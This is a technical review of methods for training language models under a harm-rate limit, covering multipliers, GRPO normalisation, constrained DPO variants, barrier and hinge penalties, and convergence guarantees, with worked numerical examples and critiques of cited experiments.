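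There is less evidence for language models than for robots. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models. Their update replaces the latest excess, g_t, with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates the trend one step ahead. The extra differences, g_t − g_(t−1), sum over a run to the current excess, so they give the multiplier a proportional term with the same coefficient as the integral term. The run with this change met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the run without it ended with worse safety scores.

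However, they deliberately chose aggressive step sizes. Their multiplier step was 0.5, compared with at most 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and their policy's learning rate was about five times higher. They also scored the results with the same two models they had trained against. So the correction helps when training is unstable, but we don't know whether it improves a well-tuned run. If the multiplier and the cost keep oscillating together, the correction is worth trying, but only after a smaller step, which just takes more time.

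### Group-relative training

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic, in place of the algorithm in Safe RLHF. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

That division interferes with the multiplier in the obvious approach, which is to compute r − λc for each response and then normalise. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effective weight on the cost then becomes λ times the standard deviation of the cost, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. If rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 2, costs have one of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated, then at λ = 1 the effective weights are 0.995 on reward and 0.10 on cost. At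 λ = 10, both are 0.71. The tenfold increase in λ gives the cost only seven times the weight and also lowers the weight on the reward. The exact figures differ from prompt to prompt.

In a special case, the multiplier has no effect. Han rewarded responses to harmful requests by 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability of harm, so subtracting the penalty λp gives 1 − (1 + λ)p. The factor 1 + λ scales both the reward differences within a group and the group's standard deviation, so it cancels when the differences are divided by the standard deviation. In training, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the policy safer. Its harm rate on held-out prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% with no limit.

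Girgis and colleagues normalise reward and cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards. On a driving benchmark, this raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 on ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder synthetic ones. With combined normalisation, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum without meeting its target. They also trained language models to give short solutions to school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint. At 7 billion parameters, 88.7% of answers were correct with separate normalisation and 73.1% with combined normalisation. None of their experiments involved harmful text. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same construction to keep robot arms from hitting obstacles.

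Separate normalisation introduces its own distortion. A prompt whose responses differ only slightly in cost gets as much influence as one where some responses are dangerous and others are fine, because the division gives both groups the same spread. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. Han tried another repair, subtracting the group's average without dividing. Both repairs let the multiplier take effect. Separate normalisation resulted in less harm, while skipping the division kept the policy closer to its starting point.

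### Two limits and a biased scorer

*Safety as a Budget* (November 2026) also demonstrates most clearly how a biased classifier affects the multiplier. The experiment behind the paper's bias formula, which was given in the first section, is small and unusually well controlled.

Han fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images as well as text, on 120 harmful and 200 benign prompts for 80 steps. One multiplier enforced a 10% limit on harmful answers to the harmful prompts, and the other enforced a 10% limit on refusals of the benign ones. A frozen 4-billion-parameter language model scored each response by answering yes-or-no questions about it. A different, larger model judged the final policies on 1,037 adversarial prompts not used in training.

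The limits reduced harm only from 8.9% to 7.6% with uncorrected scores, separate normalisation and three runs per setting. The reduction was small because of the refusal limit. The scorer overstated refusals, so the refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 and pushed the policy to refuse less, while the harm multiplier pushed it to refuse more.

Han corrected the scores with a calibration map, a step-shaped curve that converts each raw score into the rate of harm or refusal that a trusted judge found at that score. Han applied the map to the penalty and to the check against the limit, but kept raw scores in the base reward because the steps would give different responses identical scores. The refusal multiplier then stayed at zero and harm fell to 4.8%. Refusals of held-out benign prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, though this was measured on only a hundred prompts. On HADES, a set of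 image-based attacks not used in training or calibration, harm was 28.9% with no limit, 23.6% with uncorrected scores, and 12.8% with corrected scores.

A second test, with a different scorer, a commercial model called Jev, changed the level of the scores but not their order. When Han inflated Jev's probabilities, both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10, so the cap determined the result instead of the limit. When Han deflated them, the harm multiplier dropped to zero and the policy ended with 12.2% harm, no better than without a limit. Jev ranked responses equally well in all cases, so a developer who picks a classifier by its ranking accuracy can end up with either failure.

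Lower limits led to lower harm rates. With Jev's unaltered scores, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave held-out harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The held-out rates differ from the limits because the limits apply to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty. The run with the 5% limit also hadn't reached it when training stopped. The estimated harm rate on training prompts was still 9%, and the multiplier was still rising.

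In a short run, the multiplier's final value is a poor guide to what a fixed weight should be. In the run with the 10% limit, λ peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42. A new run with the weight fixed at 2 gave 8.1% harm, about as good as the run with the limit, while fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about as bad as having no limit. If training had converged, the final λ should have been the right fixed weight, but 80 steps were too few for that, and much of the reduction in harm came from the early period when λ was high.

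The study tested only one small policy, and the same judge supplied the calibration labels and graded the results. However, labels from another company's model gave nearly the same result in the version without division (6.6% against 6.1%), and a human who labelled 200 responses agreed well with the judge. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests, a simpler method, also worked surprisingly well. It brought harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the held-out benign prompts. The case for training under a limit therefore depends on the trained policy refusing fewer benign prompts.

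### Versions without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF must keep a reward model, a cost model, critics and a policy in memory at once, and it generates new text at every step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids most of this for ordinary training. It rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward as β·log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the preference data can train the policy directly, without a reward model.

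A harm limit makes this harder. The optimal policy now depends on r − λc, and no annotator has ranked responses by that quantity. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, create the missing rankings. For a given λ, they score the existing responses with a reward model and a cost model, relabel each pair according to r − λc, and run DPO on the result. They then measure the new policy's average cost, adjust λ and repeat. On 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of 0, they report:

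| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

They single out λ = 0.4 as the best policy because it has the highest reward of those within the limit, which is the right choice under the constrained problem. But given the spread of the costs, if they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of that model's responses would score as harmful, against about one in eight for Beaver-v1. The rewards aren't cleanly comparable either, since the constrained DPO models began from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from the older LLaMA. The table does suggest that Beaver-v1 left a lot of its harm allowance unused, at least on these prompts.

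Du and colleagues avoid the relabelling. They first run DPO on helpfulness data and treat the resulting model as an implicit reward model. They then train the policy on rankings of harmfulness, where the difference in cost between two responses equals their reward difference minus the policy's log-probability terms, all divided by λ. This requires training two models instead of three, and most of their experiments fit on a single GPU. Because the loss divides by λ, it can't handle a limit that doesn't bind, where λ should be zero.

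Their main version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 rather than adapting it. A second version starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts the multiplier with Safe RLHF's cost model. This adjustment took less than an hour and clearly improved the results. Beaver-v3 still did better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts, but the new method did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Beaver-v3 may have had an advantage because the first Beaver reward and cost models did the scoring.

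One-shot dualisation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the two problems completely. As Li and colleagues explain, it puts the closed-form policy into L, which leaves a formula for g(λ) with no policy in it. In the toy case this is

g(λ) = 0.5 · ln(0.8 + 0.2 · exp((1 − λ)/0.5)) + 0.02 · λ,

and its minimum is at λ = 2.25. The developer can find the multiplier from the starting model's responses alone, then train once with a fixed weight. No multiplier chases a moving policy, so nothing oscillates.

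The method's weakness is that g(λ) describes an ideal policy. Li and colleagues object that a real network may not reach that policy, in which case the computed weight is wrong for the trained model. Estimating g is also hard when β is small. With β = 0.1, a response whose r − λc is two points higher than another's counts about 485 million times as much in the average, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few high-scoring samples. Measuring the trained model's cost takes little compute, and a developer who uses this method should always do it.

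*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops both the multiplier and the numerical limit. It returns to the almost-sure constraint and treats the reward of any harmful response as minus infinity, which amounts to editing the preference data. A pair is kept as it is if the preferred response is safe, swapped if only the preferred response is harmful, and discarded if both are harmful. In theory, ordinary DPO on the edited data has the same optimum as the strictly constrained problem.

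Adding a margin Δ strengthens the push towards the safe response in pairs with one safe and one harmful response. Suppose the policy already favours the safe response by 2 on DPO's internal scale. The push to widen that gap is 12% of its maximum without a margin and 95% with Δ = 5. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged, and report better safety with competitive helpfulness for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

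SafeDPO is attractive because it has so little to tune. But a model that samples its text can't meet the strict constraint, and the procedure doesn't measure or control how many harmful responses remain. The model also learns nothing from prompts where both recorded answers were harmful, and those are presumably where the starting model most needs correcting. For a developer who has to meet a stated rate, SafeDPO looks more like a good starting point for constrained training than a replacement for it. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO did considerably worse than their own method.

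### What the convergence proofs cover

Several of these papers prove that their procedure converges. When training simply alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, the classic guarantee concerns the average over all the policies produced during training. Du and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a policy drawn at random from the K policies that training produces. The part of its error that comes from the alternation shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

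Average harm over training can meet the limit even when individual policies violate it. If training alternates between a policy with 0% harm and one with 4%, the average meets a 2% limit exactly, yet half of the policies violate it. Developers release one model, usually the last, and that model may be one that violates the limit.

Li and colleagues give an example where the last policy gets worse. In a simple contest, one side maximises and the other minimises the product of two numbers, both using small gradient steps. The numbers circle the solution and drift away from it. If the step size times the strength of the interaction is 0.1, their distance from it grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold in a thousand steps. The example has no KL penalty, which in language-model training damps the oscillation and can make the plain method settle if the steps are small enough. But in a two-response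 problem with a weak KL penalty and large steps, the plain method kept oscillating while their corrected version settled.

For the corrected version, they prove that if the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly, the last policy converges, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up within some distance of the best one. That distance depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response.

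Those conditions make the guarantees' numerical bounds hard to use. With 10^500 possible responses, the smallest probability can't be larger than 10^−500. Du and colleagues' bound has a similar problem because it grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. Both proofs also need Slater's condition. A policy that refuses everything usually satisfies it, but no policy does when the limit is below the classifier's false-alarm floor.

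Li and colleagues define cost as the learned model's score, so their convergence result does not bound the true harm rate. Du and colleagues define it as a hidden function that they assume generates the annotators' rankings and labels.

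## Penalties that rise before the limit is reached

Barrier penalties act before a violation, unlike Lagrange multipliers, which act after one. They come from interior-point methods, a family of optimisation algorithms that keep every trial solution inside the allowed region. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applied barrier penalties to reinforcement learning with constraints.

### The log barrier

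Write m for the margin d − E[c]. With a log barrier, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/t) · log(m),

where t is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The penalty is −(1/t)·log(m). Its slope, which is the extra penalty per unit of extra cost, is 1/(t·m). Halving the margin doubles the slope, and as the margin goes to zero the slope grows without bound.

At the optimum, the barrier has the same effect as a fixed weight of λ = 1/(t·m) on the cost. This makes it easy to work out where a policy settles. In the toy case with a 2% limit, the results are:

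| t | Harm rate at the optimum | Equivalent weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.58% | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.96% | 2.26 |

A larger t brings the barrier's solution closer to the exact constrained solution, which is 2% with a weight of 2.25, while a small t leaves nearly all of the allowance unused. Liu and colleagues prove that, with one constraint, the objective's value at the barrier's optimum is at most 1/t below its value at the exact solution. In the toy case with t = 100, the gap is about 0.0097, just under the bound of 0.01. Their proof treats any point where the gradient is zero as a global optimum. That holds when one can set the probability of each response directly, as in the toy case, but not in general for a neural network.

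The right value of t depends on the scale of the rewards. Unlike the right multiplier, it doesn't depend on the scale of the costs, because rescaling the margin only adds a constant to its logarithm.

The formula also shows why the policy must start inside the limit. The toy case begins with 20% harmful responses, so its margin under a 2% limit is −0.18, which has no real logarithm. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues note in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) that log-barrier methods need an additional mechanism when the policy starts outside the limit, such as a limit that adapts during training. A developer could also use a multiplier to bring the policy inside the limit, then switch to the log barrier.

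Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and a grid world, with ten random seeds per experiment. In one task, an agent collects apples and must avoid bombs, with a limit of one bomb per game on average. By the end of training, agents trained with an older method, constrained policy optimisation, averaged about one bomb per game, while those trained with the log barrier averaged about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as agents trained without a limit. The log barrier led to fewer bombs because its penalty applies even when the agent is within the limit. In tasks where greater safety reduces reward, the same penalty makes the agent give up reward it could have earned without exceeding the limit.

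The comparison with a multiplier is less informative. On the apple task with a tighter limit, a Lagrangian baseline reached a policy as good as the barrier's after a grid search over its settings, though its results varied more during training. On another task it did worst, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate. This supports their claim that t is easier to tune because reward and cost both rise with it, which lets a binary search find a good value. But each step of that search is a full training run.

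In their main apple experiment, the limit was 0.1 bombs, but a randomly initialised agent collected about 0.8. The log penalty is undefined at that level, and the published algorithm has no step for bringing the agent under the limit, so it is unclear how training could start from there.

### A barrier that continues past the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), deals with this by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line. Let g be the cost minus the limit, so that g is negative inside the limit. The penalty is

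- −(1/τ)·log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²,
- τ·g − (1/τ)·log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise.

The constant τ plays the role of t. The two pieces meet at g = −1/τ², where both have the same value and a slope of τ. The slope stays at τ for larger g, so the penalty is defined at and beyond the limit, and it steadily pushes a policy that starts over the limit back toward it.

The fixed slope also means that a policy that gains more than τ in reward for each extra unit of cost will cross the limit and keep going. A pure log barrier prevents this in theory, but in practice a large training step can jump over it.

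Yang and colleagues compared their method with four others on simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without one. These are their results for the extended barrier and for a Lagrangian method, averaged over six seeds:

| Robot (cost limit) | Barrier: reward | Barrier: cost | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
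| Hopper (250) | 1,342 | 240 ± 3 | 1,307 | 260 ± 40 |
| Walker (333) | 3,573 | 313 ± 18 | 2,786 | 296 ± 61 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 | 448 ± 9 | 3,444 | 467 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 | 432 ± 16 | 3,303 | 515 ± 294 |

The barrier's average cost stayed within the limit every time and used 94% to 96% of the allowance, so acting early wasted little of it. The much narrower intervals may be more useful to a developer, who usually trains a model only once. The guarantee is not absolute, though. In tests on ten new random seeds, the trained barrier agents slightly exceeded the limit on two of the four robots, with costs of 252.5 for Hopper and 465.9 for Ant.

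Several things besides the barrier could explain these results. The method adds a second reward that guides exploration near the limit, and the Lagrangian baseline didn't have it. The listed settings also cap the baseline's multiplier at 2, whereas the barrier's slope can reach its τ of 20. The units matter too, because with τ = 20 the straight part of the barrier begins only 0.0025 below the limit, while the costs are in the hundreds. If the implementation applied the formula to raw costs, the slope at a margin of 10 was only 0.005, and the penalty was close to a hinge with a weight of 20.

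The theory doesn't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues claim to prove that their barrier method accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, by an amount that grows without limit over training. They derive a lower bound on each method's improvement per step and infer the result from the barrier method's higher bound. That inference doesn't hold, because Lagrangian methods may improve by much more than their own bound.

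### One limit under three penalties

Dividing the excess by the limit avoids the problem with units. For a 2% limit, let g = (harm rate − 2%)/2%, so g is −1 at a harm rate of zero and −0.5 at 1%. With τ = 5, the straight part begins at g = −0.04, a harm rate of 1.92%. The slopes below are per unit of g, and the hinge has a weight of 5 to match.

| True harm rate | Extended barrier | Hinge | Multiplier |
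|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | λ, falling |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0 | λ, falling |
| 1.5% | 0.8 | 0 | λ, falling |
| 1.9% | 4 | 0 | λ, falling |
| 2.1% | 5 | 5 | λ, rising |
| 4% | 5 | 5 | λ, rising |

A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the harm rate raises g by 0.05. The barrier penalizes this rise by about 0.02 reward points when the rate is near 1%, and by about 0.2 when it is near 1.9%. The hinge adds no penalty at either rate. The multiplier's penalty depends on how the multiplier has changed earlier in training. Yang and colleagues draw a Lagrangian penalty as zero inside the limit, but that picture fits a hinge better, since a multiplier takes time to fall after the harm rate drops below the limit.

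Whether these slopes are large depends on the rewards. In the toy case, the right weight of 2.25 per unit of harm rate is only 0.045 per unit of g. A barrier with τ = 5 has a steeper slope than that even at a harm rate of zero, so it would push harm down to almost nothing. Getting the policy that the right weight produces takes a τ of about 100 or more.

The table also assumes that the algorithm is given the true rate, but it estimates the rate from a batch. At a true rate of 1.9%, a batch of 512 responses contains 9.7 flagged ones on average, and the standard error of the measured rate is 0.6 percentage points, six times the 0.1-point gap to the limit. About 38% of batches will have 11 or more flagged responses and so appear to violate the limit.

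A pure log barrier is undefined for those batches. The extended barrier is always defined, but its slope jumps from 0.9 with eight flagged responses to 1.7 with nine and 5 with ten or more, so one borderline verdict from the classifier can triple the slope. Averaged over batches, the slope is about 3, less than the 4 it should be at the true rate.

Noise in small batches makes the hinge act before the limit too. The hinge switches on in roughly 2% of batches when the true rate is 1%, in 15% at 1.5%, and in 38% at 1.9%. Multiplying these shares by the hinge's weight of 5 gives average slopes of about 0.1, 0.8 and 1.9. The slope at 1.5% is almost the same as that of a barrier computed from the true rate, so the two penalties differ less in practice than they do on a graph.

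Averaging over more responses would make the estimated rate more precise, but a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the distance between 1.9% and 2%, requires about 75,000 responses, or 146 batches. The policy changes over that many batches, so the estimate would describe an older policy, and the penalty would lag as a multiplier does. A developer can instead use a smaller τ, which spreads the rise over a wider range of rates. This makes single responses matter less but leaves more of the allowance unused.

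### Penalties with a ceiling

Some designers avoid steep slopes altogether. Panchal and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk smoothly, with separate limits on quantities such as joint acceleration for the upper and lower body. Their penalty is a probability that the episode ends early, which costs the robot all its future reward. It starts at 70% of the limit. If u runs from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit, the penalty is proportional to

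1 − (1 − u)^κ,

with κ = 2 in their main setting. This curve is steepest where it starts and flat at the limit, the reverse of a log barrier. Before scaling, its slope per unit of the normalised quantity is 6.7 at 70% of the limit, 3.3 at 85% and zero at 100%. Past the limit the penalty rises again with the size of the violation, up to a maximum.

With this barrier, the average rate at which the upper body's commands changed fell from 0.83 to 0.65, and the lower body's fell from 5.99 to 5.02. Lower-body acceleration fell by about a sixth. Upper-body acceleration fell from 4.00 to 3.80, which was less than the spread between runs. Most of the robot's gain over earlier methods came from the separate limits, which stayed in place when the team removed the barrier.

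Their most useful result for other fields concerns when the penalty should begin:

| Penalty begins at | Upper-body acceleration over limit | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the limit | 0.16% of steps | 37.2 |
| 70% of the limit | 0.10% of steps | 35.0 |
| 50% of the limit | 3.50% of steps | 27.5 |

Starting the penalty at 50% made training collapse, with less reward and far more violations. An earlier penalty is therefore not always safer. Panchal and colleagues attribute the collapse to an immediate rise in the chance of early termination, so the result may apply only to penalties that end the episode.

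This penalty shape would be risky for an average harm rate. Under a 2% limit, the penalty would begin at 1.4% and weaken as the rate rose. A policy with enough to gain from crossing 1.4% would be discouraged less and less as it approached 2%, so it would tend to settle at either 1.4% or 2%.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that also levels off at a maximum. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses one to choose among finished responses, without training the model. The system collects several candidate answers and a refusal, and scores each for helpfulness and risk. It then chooses the probability of giving each answer to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average extra risk, relative to the refusal, under a cap. The refusal always satisfies the cap, so the system always has a starting point within it.

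With a strict cap, the best choice often lies exactly on the boundary, where a tiny error in a risk score can change which answer is chosen. When the language model scores its own candidates, the scores are noisy, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use a sigmoid penalty with its smoothness parameter set to 30. If that parameter multiplies the excess risk inside the sigmoid, as is usual, the penalty rises from 5% to 95% of its maximum as the risk score increases by about 0.2.

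The sigmoid version did best on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, for four of five models. With LLaMA-2-7B it chose the right answer 54.8% of the time, against 45.7% for the best alternative. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 39.0%, against 44.6% for the best alternative, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to that model's poor risk scores. These comparisons are with other ways of ranking answers, so they don't show how much the sigmoid adds to a strict cap.

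A sigmoid would be hard to use in training, because a policy that starts far over the limit is on the flat top of the curve, where a small reduction in harm hardly changes the penalty. This matters less when the system chooses among finished answers, because it can pick a safe one directly.

BarrierSteer puts barriers on a language model's internal states, the numbers the network computes while it processes text, rather than on the policy's average cost. We would therefore learn little from its results about how a barrier penalty behaves during training.

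### The hinge penalty as the opposing choice

Pandit and colleagues take the view that a penalty should do nothing until the policy exceeds the limit. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), maximises

E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d),

with a fixed λ and the usual KL penalty on top. At each update, the algorithm checks whether the batch's average cost is over the limit. If it is, the cost gradient enters the update with weight λ, and otherwise the update ignores cost.

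Optimisation researchers call this an exact penalty, because a large enough finite weight gives the exact constrained solution. In the toy case, a hinge weight of 1 gives a harm rate of 20%, a weight of 2 gives 3.3%, and any weight above 2.25 gives exactly 2%, the limit. With a weight that large, the policy can gain reward without penalty by becoming more harmful until it reaches the limit, beyond which the penalty outweighs the gain. A fixed weight of 3 that also applied below the limit would lower the rate to 0.5%. Developers who use a hinge therefore need only a rough estimate of the right weight, as long as the weight they choose is high enough.

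A very high weight λ also causes a problem in practice. The penalty's slope jumps from zero to λ at the limit, so a policy near the limit alternates between updates unaffected by the penalty and updates determined almost entirely by it.

### What the CS-RLHF theorem guarantees

Suppose all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε. According to a theorem by Pandit and colleagues, the best policy for the hinge objective then exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

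A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε can't be the best one. Its penalty is more than R_max and its reward is at most R_max, so its total is negative. The best policy within the limit has no penalty, and in the proof its total is at least zero.

The last step fails when rewards can be negative, which the theorem allows. A policy within the limit may then have a total as low as −R_max. Suppose a prompt has a harmful response (reward 1, cost 1) and a safe one (reward −1, cost 0), with a 2% limit and ε = 0.8. The theorem requires λ = 1.25. Always giving the harmful response has a total of 1 − 1.25 × 0.98, or about −0.23. Giving it 2% of the time, the most the limit allows, has a total of −0.96. The hinge objective is therefore higher for the policy that is always harmful, which exceeds the limit by 0.98.

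Negative rewards are common because reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero point. Replacing R_max with 2·R_max fixes the proof. In the example, λ becomes 2.5 and the always-harmful policy scores −1.45, so the policy within the limit scores higher. The KL penalty, which the proof leaves out, raises the requirement to 2·R_max plus β times the KL divergence of some policy within the limit.

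The correction matters little at the values Pandit and colleagues used, which were λ = 20 with scores clipped at 50. If rewards can reach 50, their version of the theorem allows harm to exceed the limit by 2.5, and the corrected version allows 5. Harm is measured from 0 to 1, so neither version rules anything out. Under the corrected version, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point with rewards between −1 and 1 would require a λ of at least 200. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they use a moderate λ and no information about R_max.

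The theorem also concerns the best possible policy for the objective, which training may not find. It bounds the classifier's average score, so a harmful response that the classifier scores as harmless counts as harmless in the proof.

### What the CS-RLHF experiments found

The empirical results are stronger than the theorem. The full comparison on the 200 jailbreak prompts, which come from the public set JailbreakBench, pairs each classifier with each penalty. Human evaluators judged the answers:

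| Classifier | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The hinge raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 points with the older classifier and by 20.5 points with the new one. With 200 prompts, the smaller gain is a little over two standard errors and the larger is more than five. WildGuard, a guard model not used in the training, showed a similar pattern. On a set of the team's own prompts, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. The full method, CS-RLHF, didn't seem to refuse more than Safe RLHF. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, human reviewers counted 225 appropriate answers from CS-RLHF and 221 from Safe RLHF.

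It's less clear that the shape of the penalty caused the gain. The hinge runs used a weight of 20. In a separate test, Pandit and colleagues compared a λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed λ of 30, and many jailbreak responses remained unsafe under the lower weights. If the multiplier in the main comparison was also well below 20, the hinge runs may have done better because their penalty had a larger weight. A run with a constant weight of 20 and no hinge would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

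The stated limit adds to the doubt. Pandit and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] ≤ d and list d as −0.4 and −0.5, but their classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. No policy could meet that limit as written, so the hinge would never switch off and the method would be a fixed weight of 20. More likely, they used the opposite sign convention, as Dai and colleagues do, and the limit was an average score of 0.4 or 0.5. That would be very loose for a policy that ended up giving unsafe answers to only 8.5% of jailbreak prompts.

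The run with λ = 30 suggests the same thing. In theory, raising the weight of a hinge above the necessary minimum changes nothing. In the experiment, all responses moved into the safe region, but many became much less helpful. Training evidently still penalised harm within the limit. Either a hinge that never switched off or noise in the check against the limit would have this effect. The settings list four prompts per device on a machine with four GPUs, so each check may have used as few as 16 responses.

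The experiments show that a penalty with a high constant weight can work well, with no multiplier to tune, but they are weak evidence that a penalty should stay at zero until harm reaches the limit.

### Keeping every policy in training within the limit

Barriers are most clearly useful when a violation during training is itself harmful, for example because real users see the responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) gives a log-barrier method for this case. The method learns directly from people's judgments, without a reward model or harm classifier.

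Each iteration has three parts.

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and evaluators say whether each is acceptably harmless. The algorithm estimates the margin from their answers, then subtracts an allowance for sampling error. The barrier therefore acts as if the policy were closer to the limit than it probably is.
2. The algorithm nudges the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. For each direction, evaluators compare a response from the nudged policy with one from the original, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their answers show which directions improve each quality.
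3. The algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that most improves the barrier objective. It keeps the step small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

The paper assumes, among other things, that the initial policy is within the harm limit. Under these assumptions, every policy stays within the limit with high probability, including the slightly altered policies used only to collect comparisons.

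The margin m must be estimated precisely because it is in the denominator of the barrier's slope, so a small error in it changes the slope by an amount proportional to 1/m². In the earlier example with batches of 512, an allowance of two standard errors would require a true harm rate of about 1.1% to be confident of meeting a 2% limit. In the paper's analysis, the margin must be accurate to the order of ε² to get within about ε of the best policy. The total number of human judgments grows as ε⁻⁸ + k⁵·ε⁻⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of parameters being trained.

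The language-model experiment was correspondingly small. It used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, but trained only eight parameters. The Beaver reward and cost models simulated 256 evaluators for each question. With a single harm constraint, the stated batch sizes come to about 157 million simulated judgments over a 300-iteration run.

Over three seeds, the barrier method never violated the limit, and its smallest estimated margin was 0.025. A multiplier method using the same kind of feedback exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its iterations, by as much as 0.51. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the barrier and to 2.94 with the multiplier. In a synthetic problem with six states and three actions, the barrier method again had no violations, while the multiplier method violated a constraint in about two thirds of its iterations.

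Based on these figures, the multiplier is the better choice for a developer who cares only about the released model. The multiplier's policies that met the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, still above the barrier's 2.74, so the developer could train with a multiplier and release a checkpoint that meets the limit.

Most of the experimental evidence for barriers comes from control tasks, in which Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Panchal and colleagues trained agents that move through physical or simulated spaces. The experiment with eight trainable parameters used a language model, but it differs greatly from an ordinary training run. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh worked with language models but trained none of them. The hinge has better support for language models, since Pandit and colleagues trained complete language-model policies with it.

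The control results may not carry over to language models, because a harm limit is usually much closer to zero. Yang and colleagues' robots could incur hundreds of units of cost per episode, and their limits were half of what an unconstrained agent would incur. A 2% limit on a batch of 512 allows ten flagged responses, and that count varies by about three from chance alone. But many current models have already had safety training and may start well inside the limit, which removes the main obstacle to using a barrier. A developer can check by measuring the starting model's harm rate on the training prompts. If that rate is already below the limit by several standard errors, an extended barrier on the relative excess is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, a multiplier or a hinge is simpler to start with.

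## Choosing how strict the limit should be for rare and severe harm

Multipliers, barriers and hinges usually control one number, the average over all responses. That average can meet the limit while most of the harm falls on a small group of users. Suppose a policy answers 10,000 prompts under a 1% limit:

| Category (invented) | Prompts | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
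| Medicine and law | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,200 | 24 | 2% |
| Self-harm | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The total meets the limit, yet one in five people who write about self-harm get a harmful answer.

Tightening the overall limit is a clumsy way to reduce harm in one category. In the closed-form solution, a higher multiplier divides the odds of harm by the same factor in every category. If we treat each category as a single prompt, halving the limit to 0.5% still leaves the harm rate for self-harm prompts at about 10%. Bringing that rate down to 1% would take an overall limit of about 0.05%. With β = 0.5, lowering the limit from 1% to 0.05% adds 1.6 reward points to the penalty on every harmful response, including those in categories that were already well under 1%.

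### Separate limits for categories and prompts

A developer can instead require E[c | category k] ≤ d_k for each category k, with a separate multiplier for each. In the example, only the multipliers for self-harm and cybersecurity would then rise. But a batch of 512 prompts from this mix contains only about 15 on self-harm, so a single flagged response moves the measured rate from 0% to nearly 7%. Small categories therefore need extra prompts in each batch, or an average over many batches.

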